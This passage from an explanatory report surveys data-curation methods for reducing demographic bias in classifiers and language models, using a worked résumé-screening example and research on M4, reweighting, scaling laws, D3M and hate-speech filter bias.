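Suppose the employer has 100 shortlisted résumés, 40 of them from women, and 100 rejected ones, 50 of them from women, and wants women to make up half of each group. M4 can treat the weights as probabilities of keeping each résumé. The solution that keeps the most résumés drops only a third of the shortlisted men, chosen at random. This leaves 180 résumés, half of them from women, with 40 women and 40 men among those shortlisted.

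M4 accepts any number of groups and labels, and groups can overlap. In a trial run, the researchers used it to balance gender and age while also weakening gender's links to age and occupation. When the weights cannot satisfy every condition, M4 penalises violations to find a compromise. But it considers each group separately, so data that meet every condition for sex and for age can still exclude older women unless the curator enters them as a separate group.

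Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used M4 to prepare data for more than 150 models, each trained on a billion image-caption pairs. They balanced perceived gender and removed its correlation with occupations. In a third version of the data, they also removed its correlation with related items, such as computers and briefcases. They reasoned that a model might still link pilots with men because cockpits look like machines, and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data.

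Balancing reduced both representation bias and association bias. The researchers measured representation bias by checking whether a model favoured "man" or "woman" as a label for images that mostly contain no people. Including the related items reduced this bias further, but made association bias worse than balancing gender and occupation alone. This is probably because M4 could not satisfy all the added conditions at once, so it met the original ones less well. A curator who keeps adding fairness conditions to a single dataset may run into the same problem.

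The two biases also responded differently to the order of training. Representation bias depended mostly on the data the model saw last, even when this was only the final 10% of training. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that came first or last. The researchers therefore recommend balancing the data from the start. The eye-bag results, in which 1,024 photographs were enough to weaken an association, may differ because Wang and Russakovsky trained a classifier for only the label they were correcting, while the CLIP models went on learning from captions about everything. The final 10% of CLIP training was also 100 million examples, so its effect is weak evidence about small finetuning datasets.

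Balanced data made the models better at classifying images but worse at matching images with captions. M4 had discarded about 10% of the examples and left fewer images of people. People are rare in the classification tests but appear in more than 40% of the COCO images used for matching. The models remained about as good at recognising gender, so they had not become fairer by losing that ability.

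With cleaner data and a newer type of model, balancing no longer reduced quality. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and the model found the right COCO caption 87.1% of the time, up from 86.0%. But much of the bias remained when the researchers showed the model one man and one woman and asked which had a given occupation. For the most biased occupation in one set of faces, the model chose the favoured gender about 69% of the time without balancing and 65% with it.

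A test on tabular data also suggests that changing the make-up of the data has limits. When the task was to predict income, balancing the data with M4 reduced the difference in selection rates between men and women from 18.6 to 9.1 percentage points, while the error rate rose from 14.5% to 15.6%. A method that changes the training procedure rather than the data reduced the difference to 1.0 point, with an error rate of 16.4%.

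### Correcting language models before or during finetuning

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) test the bias transfer hypothesis, their name for the assumption that bias in a pretrained language model carries over to every later task. If it does, it would be most efficient to correct the bias once, before anyone finetunes the model. For the test, they finetuned the language model RoBERTa to identify people's occupations from online biographies and to flag toxic comments.

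Changing the pretrained model made little difference to the disparities that appeared after finetuning on the biographies. The researchers tried removing gender associations from its word representations, adding random noise, and skipping pretraining altogether. For example, the model correctly identified surgeons about 1.3 times as often when their biographies used "he" as when they used "she", however strong the correction was.

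The make-up of the finetuning data predicted these disparities much better than the pretrained model's bias did. A 10% increase in the prevalence of "she" biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in women's true positive rate relative to men's. Reducing the pretrained model's bias by as much as the correction did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%.

Steed and colleagues equalised the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation, but the pattern of bias was almost the same as before, with a correlation of 0.94. The correlation could be high even if bias had fallen uniformly, but the gaps for the occupations they plotted hardly changed. The original relationship was therefore only a correlation, and the number of women in an occupation probably reflects other differences, such as how people write about them. The researchers had already removed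 the pronouns, so the model was relying on other words, which resampling does not change.

Deleting comments that mention particular groups was no more effective. The pretrained model still classified the single word "gay" as toxic after finetuning on data without the word. Only a model with no pretraining lost the pattern, and only when the researchers deleted every mention. Other changes to the data might still work, because deletion gives a model no evidence against associations it has already learned. The eye-bag experiments added women with eye bags as counterexamples. The equivalent here would be to add harmless comments that use the word "gay", which Steed and colleagues did not try.

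Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had reached a more hopeful conclusion about early correction. They finetuned RoBERTa on one dataset with a penalty for bias, then on another without the penalty. In two of their tests, the model had to detect hate speech on the social network Gab and on Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. For each of several groups, they measured how far the false positive rate for sentences mentioning that group differed from the overall rate. The table shows the sum of these differences, so lower numbers mean less bias.

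| Training | Stormfront first, then Gab | Gab first, then Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
| Second dataset only, no correction | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Both datasets, no correction | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Both datasets, correction on the first | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Second dataset only, with correction | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Correcting the model early worked better than not correcting it, but most of the improvement came from training on an extra dataset, which helped even without correction. The early correction itself accounts for less than two points in each column, and results from some runs differed by more than that. Early correction helped more clearly when both stages used posts from Gab, reducing the figure from 17.7 to 10.0. In all these cases, correcting the model during the final finetuning worked best.

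The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Jin and colleagues made their early correction by finetuning on a similar task, while Steed and colleagues altered the pretrained model directly. Steed and colleagues regard the earlier study's results as consistent with their own. Both studies support correcting bias as close as possible to the final task. Freezing the early layers to preserve a correction doesn't seem to be a reliable alternative, since it increased bias in two of the three cases that Jin and colleagues tested.

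The results of trying to correct several biases in one model depended heavily on the combination. A model trained on Gab posts and tweets was less likely than an uncorrected model to flag tweets in African American English or harmless mentions of groups. Compared with correcting only the bias about groups, its score for that bias was slightly worse on Stormfront (8.4 instead of 6.9) but slightly better on two other measures. When Stormfront posts replaced the Gab posts, one version scored 21.3 on Gab, no better than with no correction. Adding a third correction, for gender stereotypes, made one version fail in five of six runs at working out whom a pronoun refers to. These experiments used training penalties, so the conflicts may come from the penalties rather than from the mix of data.

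### Forgetting and relearning stereotypes

*Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that language models corrected for stereotypes can relearn them from a later task. An employer who finetunes a corrected model on past hiring decisions would run this risk.

Their own experiments test how the correction affects the rest of the model. They finetuned BERT and a one-billion-parameter Llama model on news text with the gendered words swapped, so that a cardiologist who had been "he" became "she". This brought the models close to the ideal score of 50 on StereoSet, the stereotype test described earlier.

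However, news text with no gendered words also brought BERT's stereotype score to 50, and further training on it pushed the model towards the opposite stereotypes. Even the original, stereotyped text lowered the score. Part of the apparent improvement must therefore come from forgetting, as finetuning overwrites what the model learned in pretraining. A curator could check this by finetuning a second copy of the model on the same amount of unrelated text. If that copy's score improves just as much, the careful choice of examples has achieved little.

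Models that forgot more, meaning they became worse at predicting ordinary text, also did worse when the researchers later trained them to judge whether sentences were positive or negative. Adding neutral text, a common way to protect a model's general abilities, made the forgetting worse. Penalising large changes to the model's predictions did not help either. Liu and colleagues think swapping words is too crude, because it also teaches the model to associate "she" with whatever else is in the sentence, such as a request to call in the afternoon.

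BERT, RoBERTa and this version of Llama are small by current standards, so larger models may behave differently. However, Pan and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in a model with 8 billion parameters.

### Choosing which examples to keep

Two datasets with the same proportions can produce different models, because some examples affect training more than others. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares methods that choose a small part of a dataset to save computing time, using ten datasets of images and text with known spurious correlations. Many of these methods score each example by how difficult it is for a model, then keep the hardest or the easiest.

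The strength of a correlation here is how many times as common a feature is among examples with a given label as in the data as a whole, so a value of 1 means no correlation. In a version of UrbanCars in which only the object beside the car is misleading, a random tenth of the data had a value of 1.92. Keeping the hardest tenth lowered it to 1.54, and keeping the easiest tenth raised it to 2.0, the highest possible value when two objects are equally common. This makes sense because models find examples that contradict a shortcut difficult. A developer who keeps easy examples may therefore discard most of the evidence against the shortcut without noticing.

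The less biased selections produced fairer models only when they were large enough. Selecting the hardest examples improved worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group for which the model does worst, when the selection was larger than about 10% of the data for bird and car images. For two other datasets, one of them online comments, the selection had to be more than 40% of the data. Smaller selections of hard examples often did worse than random ones, even though the hard examples had weaker correlations.

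The results for UrbanCars also show how much harder the problem becomes with two shortcuts. This table gives worst-group accuracy for models trained on 40% of the data:

| Misleading feature | Random selection | Hardest examples | Equal numbers from each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 52.0% | 54.0% | 61.6% |
| Background | 44.8% | 52.0% | 64.0% |
| Both | 16.8% | 23.2% | 50.4% |

When both features are misleading, choosing difficult examples is a poor substitute for knowing each example's group. But even balancing the groups as evenly as the data allowed brought accuracy on the worst group only to about what guessing between two types of car would achieve. This kind of balancing beat random selection on seven of the ten datasets and did worse on the other three.

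Dharmasiri and colleagues then held the number of examples from each group fixed and varied only their difficulty. When the selection was small, choosing the hardest examples from each group gave worst-group accuracy similar to or lower than choosing at random. Hard examples include unusual cases and mislabelled ones, which do more damage when there are few others to outweigh them. In several of the smallest selections, leaving out the hardest 3% improved the result, even though it strengthened the spurious correlation. The employer should therefore read the four older women's résumés before giving them extra weight, because if one is mislabelled, a quarter of the model's examples of successful older women will be wrong.

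## Methods for choosing data when several objectives compete

Suppose the employer has read the four older women's résumés and found that their labels are right. It must still decide how much weight to give each of its 100 shortlisted résumés, and whether to collect more or discard some. Methods exist for each choice, but they optimise different things and would produce very different datasets.

### Three ways to reweight the résumés

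Correcting for sex alone, as we saw earlier, raises the younger candidates' share from 60% to 65%. The employer could then correct for age, but that would upset the balance between the sexes, so it would correct for sex again and keep alternating. Statisticians call this iterative proportional fitting, or raking, and use it to make survey samples match a population. Each round upsets the balance less than the one before. The younger share is 65%, 54.7%, 51.5% and 50.5% after the first four corrections for sex, and the weights soon settle at values that balance both attributes.

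Older women still have only 10.7% of the total weight in this solution. Raking scales whole rows and columns of the table, so it preserves the association between sex and age. The ratio of younger to older candidates is 13.5 times as high among women as among men, both before and after. To remove the association too, the employer can give each of the four groups a quarter of the weight:

| Total weight | Sex balanced | Both totals balanced | Four equal groups |
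|---|---|---|---|
| 36 younger women | 45 | 39.3 | 25 |
| 4 older women | 5 | 10.7 | 25 |
| 24 younger men | 20 | 10.7 | 25 |
| 36 older men | 30 | 39.3 | 25 |
| Weight of each older woman | 1.25 | 2.67 | 6.25 |
| Effective sample size | 96 | 84 | 46 |

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give about as precise an average as the weighted ones:

Effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

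With four equal groups, this is 10,000/217, or about 46. The four older women account for 156 of the 217, so nearly all the lost precision comes from relying so heavily on them. The formula is only a rough guide to how well a neural network will learn.

The rejected résumés determine whether balancing both totals is enough. Suppose there are 100, with 25 from each group. After raking, older women have 10.7 units of shortlisted weight and 25 of rejected weight, so their weighted shortlisting rate is 30%. The rate is also 30% for younger men, but it is 61% for younger women and for older men. An auditor who compared only women with men, or younger with older candidates, would find equal rates of 50%. Kearns and colleagues described this problem as fairness gerrymandering. A model finetuned on the reweighted data would learn the unequal rates.

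### Using the label as well as the group

A standard method avoids this by taking the label into account. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe how to choose weights that make a sensitive attribute independent of the label. The documentation of a software library from Holistic AI gives the weight as an expected probability divided by an observed one:

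Weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and label were unrelated. For example, 29 of the employer's 200 résumés come from older women, and half of all the résumés are shortlisted, so we would expect 14.5 shortlisted older women. There are 4, so each gets a weight of 14.5/4, or about 3.6. Each of the 25 rejected older women gets a weight of 14.5/25, or 0.58.

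After this correction, the weighted shortlisting rate is 50% in all four groups, and being an older woman no longer predicts rejection. The effective sample size of the shortlisted résumés is about 77, compared with 46 for equal groups. The employer can therefore remove this spurious correlation and keep a much larger effective sample if it accepts that older women will remain a minority in the data.

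Kamiran and Calders considered only one sensitive attribute with two values. Treating the four combinations of attribute values as separate groups extends the formula to the employer's problem, and reweighting for two attributes together worked well in the experiments on tabular data described earlier. But the method needs the group and label of every example. It also aims only at equal selection rates, so it treats any difference between groups' shortlisting rates as unfair, even if one group's applicants were better qualified.

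For training programs that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicate some examples and drop others, starting with borderline cases, and report that this reduced discrimination with little loss of accuracy. Liang, Hsieh and Lee refine the weights by also using non-sensitive attributes, which could help when groups differ in their qualifications. *FairWASP* (2023) looks for weights that meet a fairness condition while changing the data's overall distribution as little as possible.

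### Dividing a collection budget

If the employer can afford to collect more résumés, it has to decide how many should come from each group. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose a scaling law that predicts a model's loss, a measure of its errors, for each group:

Loss for a group ≈ σ² × (examples from the group)^(−p) + τ² × (all examples)^(−q) + δ

σ² measures how much the group depends on its own examples, and τ² measures how much it benefits from examples of any kind. The exponents p and q determine how quickly the loss falls, and δ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data.

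In a simple case, an employer can collect 1,000 examples in total from two groups that are equally common among future applicants. The loss is 4/n for the harder group and 1/n for the other, where each group's n is its number of examples. The average loss is lowest when moving one more example to the harder group would help that group as much as it hurts the other. The losses fall at rates of 4/n² and 1/n², which are equal when the harder group has twice as many examples.

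| Aim | Examples, harder group | Examples, easier group | Loss, harder group | Loss, easier group | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 500 | 500 | 0.0080 | 0.0020 | 0.0050 |
| Lowest average loss | 667 | 333 | 0.0060 | 0.0030 | 0.0045 |
| Equal losses | 800 | 200 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |

Even an employer who cares only about average loss should include more examples from the harder group. Using equal numbers from each group is hard to defend here, because it gives the same average loss as a split that equalises the two groups' losses, but leaves the harder group with four times the loss of the other.

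Rolf and colleagues prove that if groups differ only in size, the dataset that minimises the average loss overrepresents small groups, because a group with few examples gains more from each new one. For example, if p is 1, a group that makes up 10% of the population should make up 25% of the data.

The division is sensitive to the exponent. Rolf and colleagues estimated p at about 0.5 for an image dataset and about 0.2 or less for four others. If p is 0.5 in the example above, minimising the average loss requires 716 examples from the harder group, and equalising the losses requires 941. The choice between these aims therefore matters more when extra data reduce the loss slowly.

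In experiments on the same five datasets, the average loss barely changed over a wide range of divisions of the data, while the losses of individual groups could change considerably. Curators can therefore often help one group without raising the average loss much. Reweighting and training for the worst-off group helped most when a group was very scarce, but they helped less than collecting the right mix of data, and reweighting made predictions of book ratings worse.

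A curator won't know the scaling law in advance, so Rolf and colleagues tried to estimate it from a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each of two book genres. They then chose the mix for a new dataset that would minimise the larger of the two predicted losses. On average, this mix worked better than equal numbers or population proportions. But across ten pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre in a dataset of 40,000 reviews ranged from 0.002% to 82%, so an employer with only four older women in its data couldn't rely on this method to set exact quotas.

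### When more examples help

Adding examples from a group will help little if the model already represents that group the same way as others. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) propose checking this before collecting data by comparing the pretrained model's internal representations of two groups, using only examples with the same label. If the representations overlap almost completely, training on one group should teach the model what it needs for the other.

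They prove a version of this for models that share the same fixed representation. If the two groups' representations differ by at most ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, then changing the mix of groups can change either group's accuracy by at most 2ε, plus any change in overall accuracy. For example, if ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy stays the same, rebalancing can change either group's accuracy by at most four percentage points.

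Researchers finetuned models on data in which a group's share ranged from none to all, while the total number of examples stayed the same. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not it had trained on any, but a skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when it had trained on none of them. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing it by X-ray angle or type of procedure raised average group accuracy by about 3 points.

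These results are consistent with the success with eye bags in the previous section, because Wang and Russakovsky changed how often women in the data had eye bags, not just how many women there were. Their results for household objects fit the hypothesis well, because a bar of soap looks quite different from a pump bottle.

The check is less reliable with small samples, which exaggerate the difference between groups. Alloula and colleagues had doubts about their estimates for a dataset whose smallest group had 60 examples. They also warn that people could use the check as an excuse not to invest in data on marginalised groups. The check doesn't give the best mix for several groups at once, so the employer could use it to decide whether age or sex deserves more attention, but not to set quotas for both.

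Sometimes the missing ingredient is better information about each person. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a model's errors into three parts, each with its own remedy:

- Variance comes from the particular examples that happened to be in the training data. More examples reduce it.
- Bias, in the statistical sense, comes from a type of model that can't represent the true pattern. A more flexible model reduces it.
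- Noise is what nobody could predict from the recorded features. Only new features reduce it.

To find out whether more examples would help, a developer can train the model on larger and larger subsets of the data and plot each group's error. When the researchers did this for a model that predicts income, the gap in false negative rates between men and women fell by 40% as the data grew from 1,000 to 10,000 examples. By extending the curves, they estimated that gaps of about 4 points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates would remain even with unlimited data.

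They then looked for the people the features described badly. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of the women with high incomes but 16% of the men. In other occupations the gap was much smaller, with 54% of the women and 46% of the men missed. They suggest that the recorded job categories may explain men's pay better than women's within management, and that finer categories could help. If an employer's records describe older women's experience just as vaguely, adding a thousand more such records might not close the gap.

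### Training for the worst-off group

A developer who doesn't know the scaling law can instead adjust the training based on the model's errors. Group DRO, one of the methods tested on the car images, increases the weight of the group on which the model performs worst until it performs worse on another group. The method needs a group label for every training example.

Very small groups are a problem for this method. A large model can memorise four résumés from older women, which brings its training loss for that group close to zero. The method then shifts weight to other groups, even if the model still misjudges new applicants who are older women. If a group's labels are often wrong, its loss stays high whatever the model learns, so the method keeps giving it weight that could do more good elsewhere.

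Adaptive sampling applies the same principle to data collection. The developer trains a model, measures each group's error on separate test data, collects the next batch from the group with the highest error, and repeats. Rolf and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Abernethy and colleagues in which this method raised the accuracy of the worst-off group.

In the example with losses of 4/n and 1/n, suppose the employer starts with 100 examples from each group. It collects only from the harder group until that group has 400, and then collects four examples from it for every one from the easier group. When it reaches 1,000 examples, it has 800 from the harder group and 200 from the easier one, the same division as before, without having estimated the curves.

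Noise can make the procedure fail, however. If the harder group's loss can never fall below 0.02, it will always exceed the easier group's 0.01. The employer would then collect all 800 new examples from the harder group, which would reduce that group's loss only from 0.06 to about 0.024. At some point the employer would do better to record new features, so it should plot the learning curves that Chen, Johansson and Sontag suggest before collecting all 800 examples.

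### Removing examples that hurt the worst-off group

Balancing a dataset by deletion usually means discarding examples from large groups at random. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, remove only the examples that seem to do harm:

1. Train many models, each on a random half of the data, and use them to estimate how each training example affects the predictions for a separate validation set.
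2. Average these effects within each group of the validation set.
3. Combine the averages into one score per training example, giving more weight to groups with a higher loss.
4. Remove the examples with negative scores and train a new model on the rest.

The method requires group labels only for the validation set. A variant called Auto-D3M needs none at all, because it infers the groups from which training examples influence which predictions. The table shows worst-group accuracy on four tasks in which a label is spuriously correlated with another feature:

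| Method | Group labels needed | Age from faces | Blond hair from faces | Bird type | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 56.7% | 45.9% | 57.9% | 67.2% |
| Auto-D3M | None | 76.0% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| D3M | Validation set | 75.6% | 90.0% | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| Random deletion until groups are equal | All data | 68.5% | 88.3% | 85.5% | 67.8% |
| Equal groups by resampling | All data | 75.6% | 88.4% | 81.2% | 68.4% |
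| Group DRO | All data | 74.8% | 90.6% | 72.5% | 77.7% |

In a task that predicts age from faces, deleting examples until the groups were equal in size would remove 30,000 of 50,000, but D3M needed to remove only about 10,000. Many of the photographs with the worst scores had wrong labels, such as platinum blond hair labelled as grey. Part of the benefit may therefore come from cleaning the data, which would explain why a method with fewer group labels can outperform one with more.

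When several groups do badly, the third step involves choosing how strongly to favour the worst-off group. D3M makes each group's weight proportional to e^(β × loss), where the developer sets β. Suppose the loss is 0.9 for older women and 0.2 for each of the other three groups. If β is 0, all four groups count equally. If it is 1, older women get 40% of the weight, and if it is 5, they get 92%. Jain and colleagues used a β of 1 and did not compare different settings.

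The method was also not tested on two sensitive attributes at once. An employer could define four groups by sex and age, but would need enough older women in the validation set to estimate the effects on them. Holding back two of the four shortlisted older women for validation would leave too few in both the training and validation sets.

### Choosing a balanced subset

A curator can also build a smaller dataset one example at a time. Agarwal, Muku and colleagues (2021), in *Does Data Repair Lead to Fair Models?*, balance how often one object, such as a cup, appears with others, such as forks, sinks or people. They measure imbalance by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the counts divided by their mean, which is 0 when all counts are equal. At each step, their algorithm adds the image that leaves this number lowest. It requires labels for the objects in each image, but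 these can come from a model's predictions instead of human annotators.

The algorithm was tested on 8,459 photographs of cups from COCO, with ten other kinds of object. A random tenth of the data had a coefficient of 0.486, compared with 0.0014 for a tenth chosen by the algorithm. The balance worsened as the subset grew, with the coefficient reaching 0.14 at half the data, because the algorithm ran out of rare objects such as sinks.

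With a balanced subset of 40% of the data, the model's ability to detect cups varied less with the surrounding objects (0.077, compared with 0.105 for the full dataset), but its overall detection score fell from 47.8 to 39.2. A random subset of the same size scored 37.6, so the loss came from discarding data rather than from balancing it. Choosing a balanced subset therefore makes most sense when the curator cannot label or use all the data anyway.

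In a test on celebrity faces, the algorithm made a gender classifier much better at recognising women and slightly worse at recognising men. Curators who use it should therefore check the groups that lose examples as well as those that gain influence.

The choice of which counts to balance also matters. If the employer wants equal numbers in all four groups, it can keep only 16 résumés, four from each. If it balances only the totals for sex and age, it can keep 80 by dropping 20 of the younger men. That leaves 40 women and 40 men, and 40 younger and 40 older candidates, but it strengthens the link between sex and age. Now 90% of the women are younger and 90% of the men are older, and only eight résumés come from older women or younger men.

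### Scoring examples by their contribution

The value of one example depends on which others are in the dataset. If the dataset already has nine résumés from older women who are nurses, a tenth from an older woman who is an engineer might teach the model a lot. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members, takes this into account. An example's Shapley value is the average change in a model's performance when the example is added to each possible subset of the other data, with equal weight given to each subset size.

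Exact calculation is impossible for most datasets, since even 100 résumés have about 10^30 subsets. *SHED* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) approximates it for language models. It sorts the finetuning examples into 3,000 clusters of similar texts and takes one representative from each. It removes the representatives 60 at a time, finetuning a model after each removal to see how performance changes, and repeats the whole process ten times. Every example in a cluster gets its representative's score, and the final dataset draws mainly on the clusters with the best scores.

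Datasets with 10% of the original examples performed about as well as the full ones, or better. He and colleagues propose that curators could use fairness instead of accuracy to measure performance, but their experiments used only accuracy. The method may be harder to apply to fairness, because clustering can hide a small group. If a cluster contains 50 younger candidates and one older woman, its representative will probably be a younger candidate, and the older woman will get that candidate's score.

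If the overall objective is a weighted sum of several objectives, an example's Shapley value is the same weighted sum of its Shapley values for each objective. A curator could therefore calculate values for accuracy, the sex gap and the age gap once, then try different weights without finetuning again. This doesn't work when the objective is the loss of the worst-off group, because the worst-off group can change from one training subset to another.

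### Tuning language-model data for two goals

Most of these methods assume that the model assigns labels. For models that write text, Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Paying Alignment Tax with Contrastive Learning*, first tested existing corrections, including counterfactual augmentation, which adds copies of training texts with the words for one group swapped for those of another. This table shows what happened to a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters:

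| Groups swapped in the data | Toxicity | Truthfulness, rated by another model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 80.4 |
| Gender | 0.005 | 75.5 |
| Race | 0.009 | 39.5 |
| Religion | 0.004 | 43.9 |

Choosing the data with the lowest toxicity would have cut the model's truthfulness score by nearly half for a tiny improvement in toxicity. But the measures of truthfulness gave conflicting results. After the augmentation for race, the model's answers shared more words with the reference answers (0.52, up from 0.29), so some of the apparent loss of truthfulness may reflect a change in how the model wrote its answers.

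Korkmaz and colleagues use finetuning data to reduce toxicity and improve faithfulness at the same time, for instance when a model summarises online posts. They make good examples by translating human summaries into German, French or Spanish and back. They make bad examples by rewriting summaries to be toxic, swapping names and numbers to make them false, or making them vague. Training teaches the model to distinguish the good examples from the bad, while adjusting the emphasis on each part of the objective. They report that their method consistently made summaries less toxic and more faithful to the posts, which no existing method they tested had done.

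The vague examples are a good idea because a model can easily avoid offence by saying little. A curator could adapt the approach to several social biases by adding bad examples of each, but Korkmaz and colleagues tested only the conflict between toxicity and faithfulness. Alloula and colleagues, who worked on classification, also leave the design of data mixtures for general language models to future work.

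### Rules for combining objectives

A curator can always build several candidate datasets, finetune a model on each and compare the results. The difficulty is then to choose among them. Suppose the employer obtains these invented results, where lower numbers are better and the gaps are differences in error rates:

| Dataset | Overall error | Sex gap | Age gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: original | 10 | 12 | 12 |
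| B: sex balanced | 11 | 3 | 16 |
| C: both totals balanced | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| D: four equal groups | 16 | 4 | 5 |
| E: random deletion | 13 | 7 | 8 |

Dataset E is worse than C on every measure, so nobody has a reason to choose it. The other four form the Pareto frontier, and choosing among them requires a value judgement:

| Rule | Choice | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the three numbers | C | A point of error matters as much as a point of either gap |
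| Add them up, but count the gaps double | D | Fairness between groups is worth twice as much as accuracy |
| Minimise error, with neither gap above 8 | C | Gaps up to 8 points are tolerable, and larger ones never are |
| Minimise the sex gap first, and consider the rest only to break ties | B | No improvement in age or accuracy can justify a larger sex gap |
| Minimise the larger of the two gaps | D | Only the worst disparity matters |

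A weighted sum makes explicit how much of one objective is traded for another, but enough small gains elsewhere can outweigh a serious harm to one group. A weighted sum can also exclude reasonable compromises. Suppose three datasets have sex and age gaps of 0 and 10, 10 and 0, and 6 and 6. No choice of weights selects the third dataset, because its weighted average is always 6, while at least one of the other two has an average of 5 or less. Minimising the larger gap selects the third.

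Thresholds are easy to explain and audit, but a small, arbitrary difference in the limit can change which dataset is chosen. Lowering the limit in the example from 8 points to 5 changes the choice from C to D and raises the error from 12% to 16%. If the limit were 4, no dataset would qualify, and the employer would have to collect better data, relax the limit or abandon the model. Rejecting every dataset may be right where a large disparity is unacceptable, but a weighted sum would always select one.

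Strict priority suits requirements that must come before all others, such as a legal prohibition, but is extreme in other cases. Here it ranks B above D because B's sex gap is one point smaller, even though B's age gap is 11 points larger. The one-point difference may also be due to chance. A developer could treat differences smaller than the margin of error as ties and break them using the next objective.

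The worst-case rule, which minimises the highest group error, protects people who would count for little in an average. But it ignores how many people are affected, and it allows a large loss for everyone else in exchange for a tiny gain for the worst-off group. It also differs from minimising the largest gap between groups, although developers may describe both as protecting the worst-off.

Kamiran and Calders treat discrimination and accuracy as two objectives to optimise together. Plotting the frontier is often the most informative way to present such a conflict, because it shows how much a developer must give up on one objective to improve the other, a choice that a formula can hide. The plot still isn't neutral, because it depends on what someone has already decided to measure. The table above doesn't include the error rate for older women, so a dataset that led to a very high error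 rate for them could still be on the frontier. The plot also doesn't settle who should make the final choice.

### The levelling-down objection

Some rules can be satisfied by making people worse off. In the case with 1,000 examples, minimising the average loss gave the harder group a loss of 0.006 and the easier group 0.003. The employer could equalise these by discarding half of the easier group's examples, which would raise that group's loss to 0.006 without helping the harder group. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality.

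Chen, Johansson and Sontag prove that if the recorded features predict outcomes better for one group than for another, even the best possible model will have unequal errors. Without new information, a developer can equalise the errors only by making predictions worse for someone, as the method of Pleiss and colleagues deliberately does.

One reply is that equality can be valuable without being the only thing of value, so the levelled-down model can be rejected as worse overall even though it is better in one respect. Another is to care about the worst-off group rather than the gap between groups. On this view, an improvement matters more the worse off its recipients are, but there is never a reason to harm one group if nobody else benefits. A curator can apply this view by choosing the dataset that minimises the highest group loss and, when two datasets tie, choosing the one that is better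 for the other groups.

A different reply applies when people compete for a fixed number of places. If a model recognises suitable men more reliably than suitable women, some of those men can take places that would otherwise have gone to suitable women. Making the model less accurate for men could help some women, so it would not be pure levelling down. This defence is plausible for a shortlist of 20 applicants but not for a medical test, where a correct diagnosis for one patient doesn't disadvantage another.

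The levelling-down objection also does not apply when a change makes one group worse off but helps the other. Moving from 667 harder-group and 333 easier-group examples to 800 and 200 raises the easier group's loss from 0.003 to 0.005 but lowers the harder group's from 0.006 to 0.005. The gap between the groups would also narrow under levelling down, so the employer has to compare each group's error before and after the change to tell the two apart.

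## Conflicts seen in moderation, hiring and image generation

An employer that builds its own model can compare each group's errors before and after it changes the data, but outsiders who study systems in use usually see only the outputs. Abuse filters are an exception, because researchers have had the training data and could trace a conflict back to the labels. The evidence on hiring programs and image generators also shows conflicting biases, but it reveals much less about their causes.

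### Filters for abusive posts

Social media companies use classifiers to find abusive posts, which often target minority groups. If annotators mislabel these groups' ordinary speech as abuse in the training data, the classifier will block ordinary posts by some of the people it is meant to protect.

Sap, Card and colleagues examined two widely used collections of tweets in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019). They used the words in each tweet to estimate the probability that it was in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. The higher this probability, the more often annotators had labeled the tweet offensive in one collection (a correlation of 0.42) or abusive in the other (0.35).

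The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. The first classifier was too strict with African American English and too lenient with English more typical of white users. Among tweets that annotators had not called offensive, it labelled 46.3% of those in African American English offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the other dialect. Some of these tweets had a separate label for hate speech, so not all were harmless. The classifier passed 7.9% of toxic tweets in the English more typical of white users as harmless, compared with 1.1% of those in African American English.

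Accuracy would have given the opposite impression, since the classifier correctly labeled 94.3% of tweets in African American English and 87.5% of the others. The search for tweets had started from a list of hate speech terms, and annotators called 77% of the collected tweets offensive. The share must have been even higher for African American English, so a classifier could score well on that dialect by calling almost everything offensive.

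In an experiment with 1,351 tweets, the labels depended partly on what annotators knew. Annotators who saw only the text rated tweets in African American English as something that could offend someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when annotators were told the dialect, and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. Three quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the experiment doesn't establish which labels were right. The problem extends beyond these two collections, since Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found a similar bias in classifiers trained on five datasets.

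### Attempts to correct the filters

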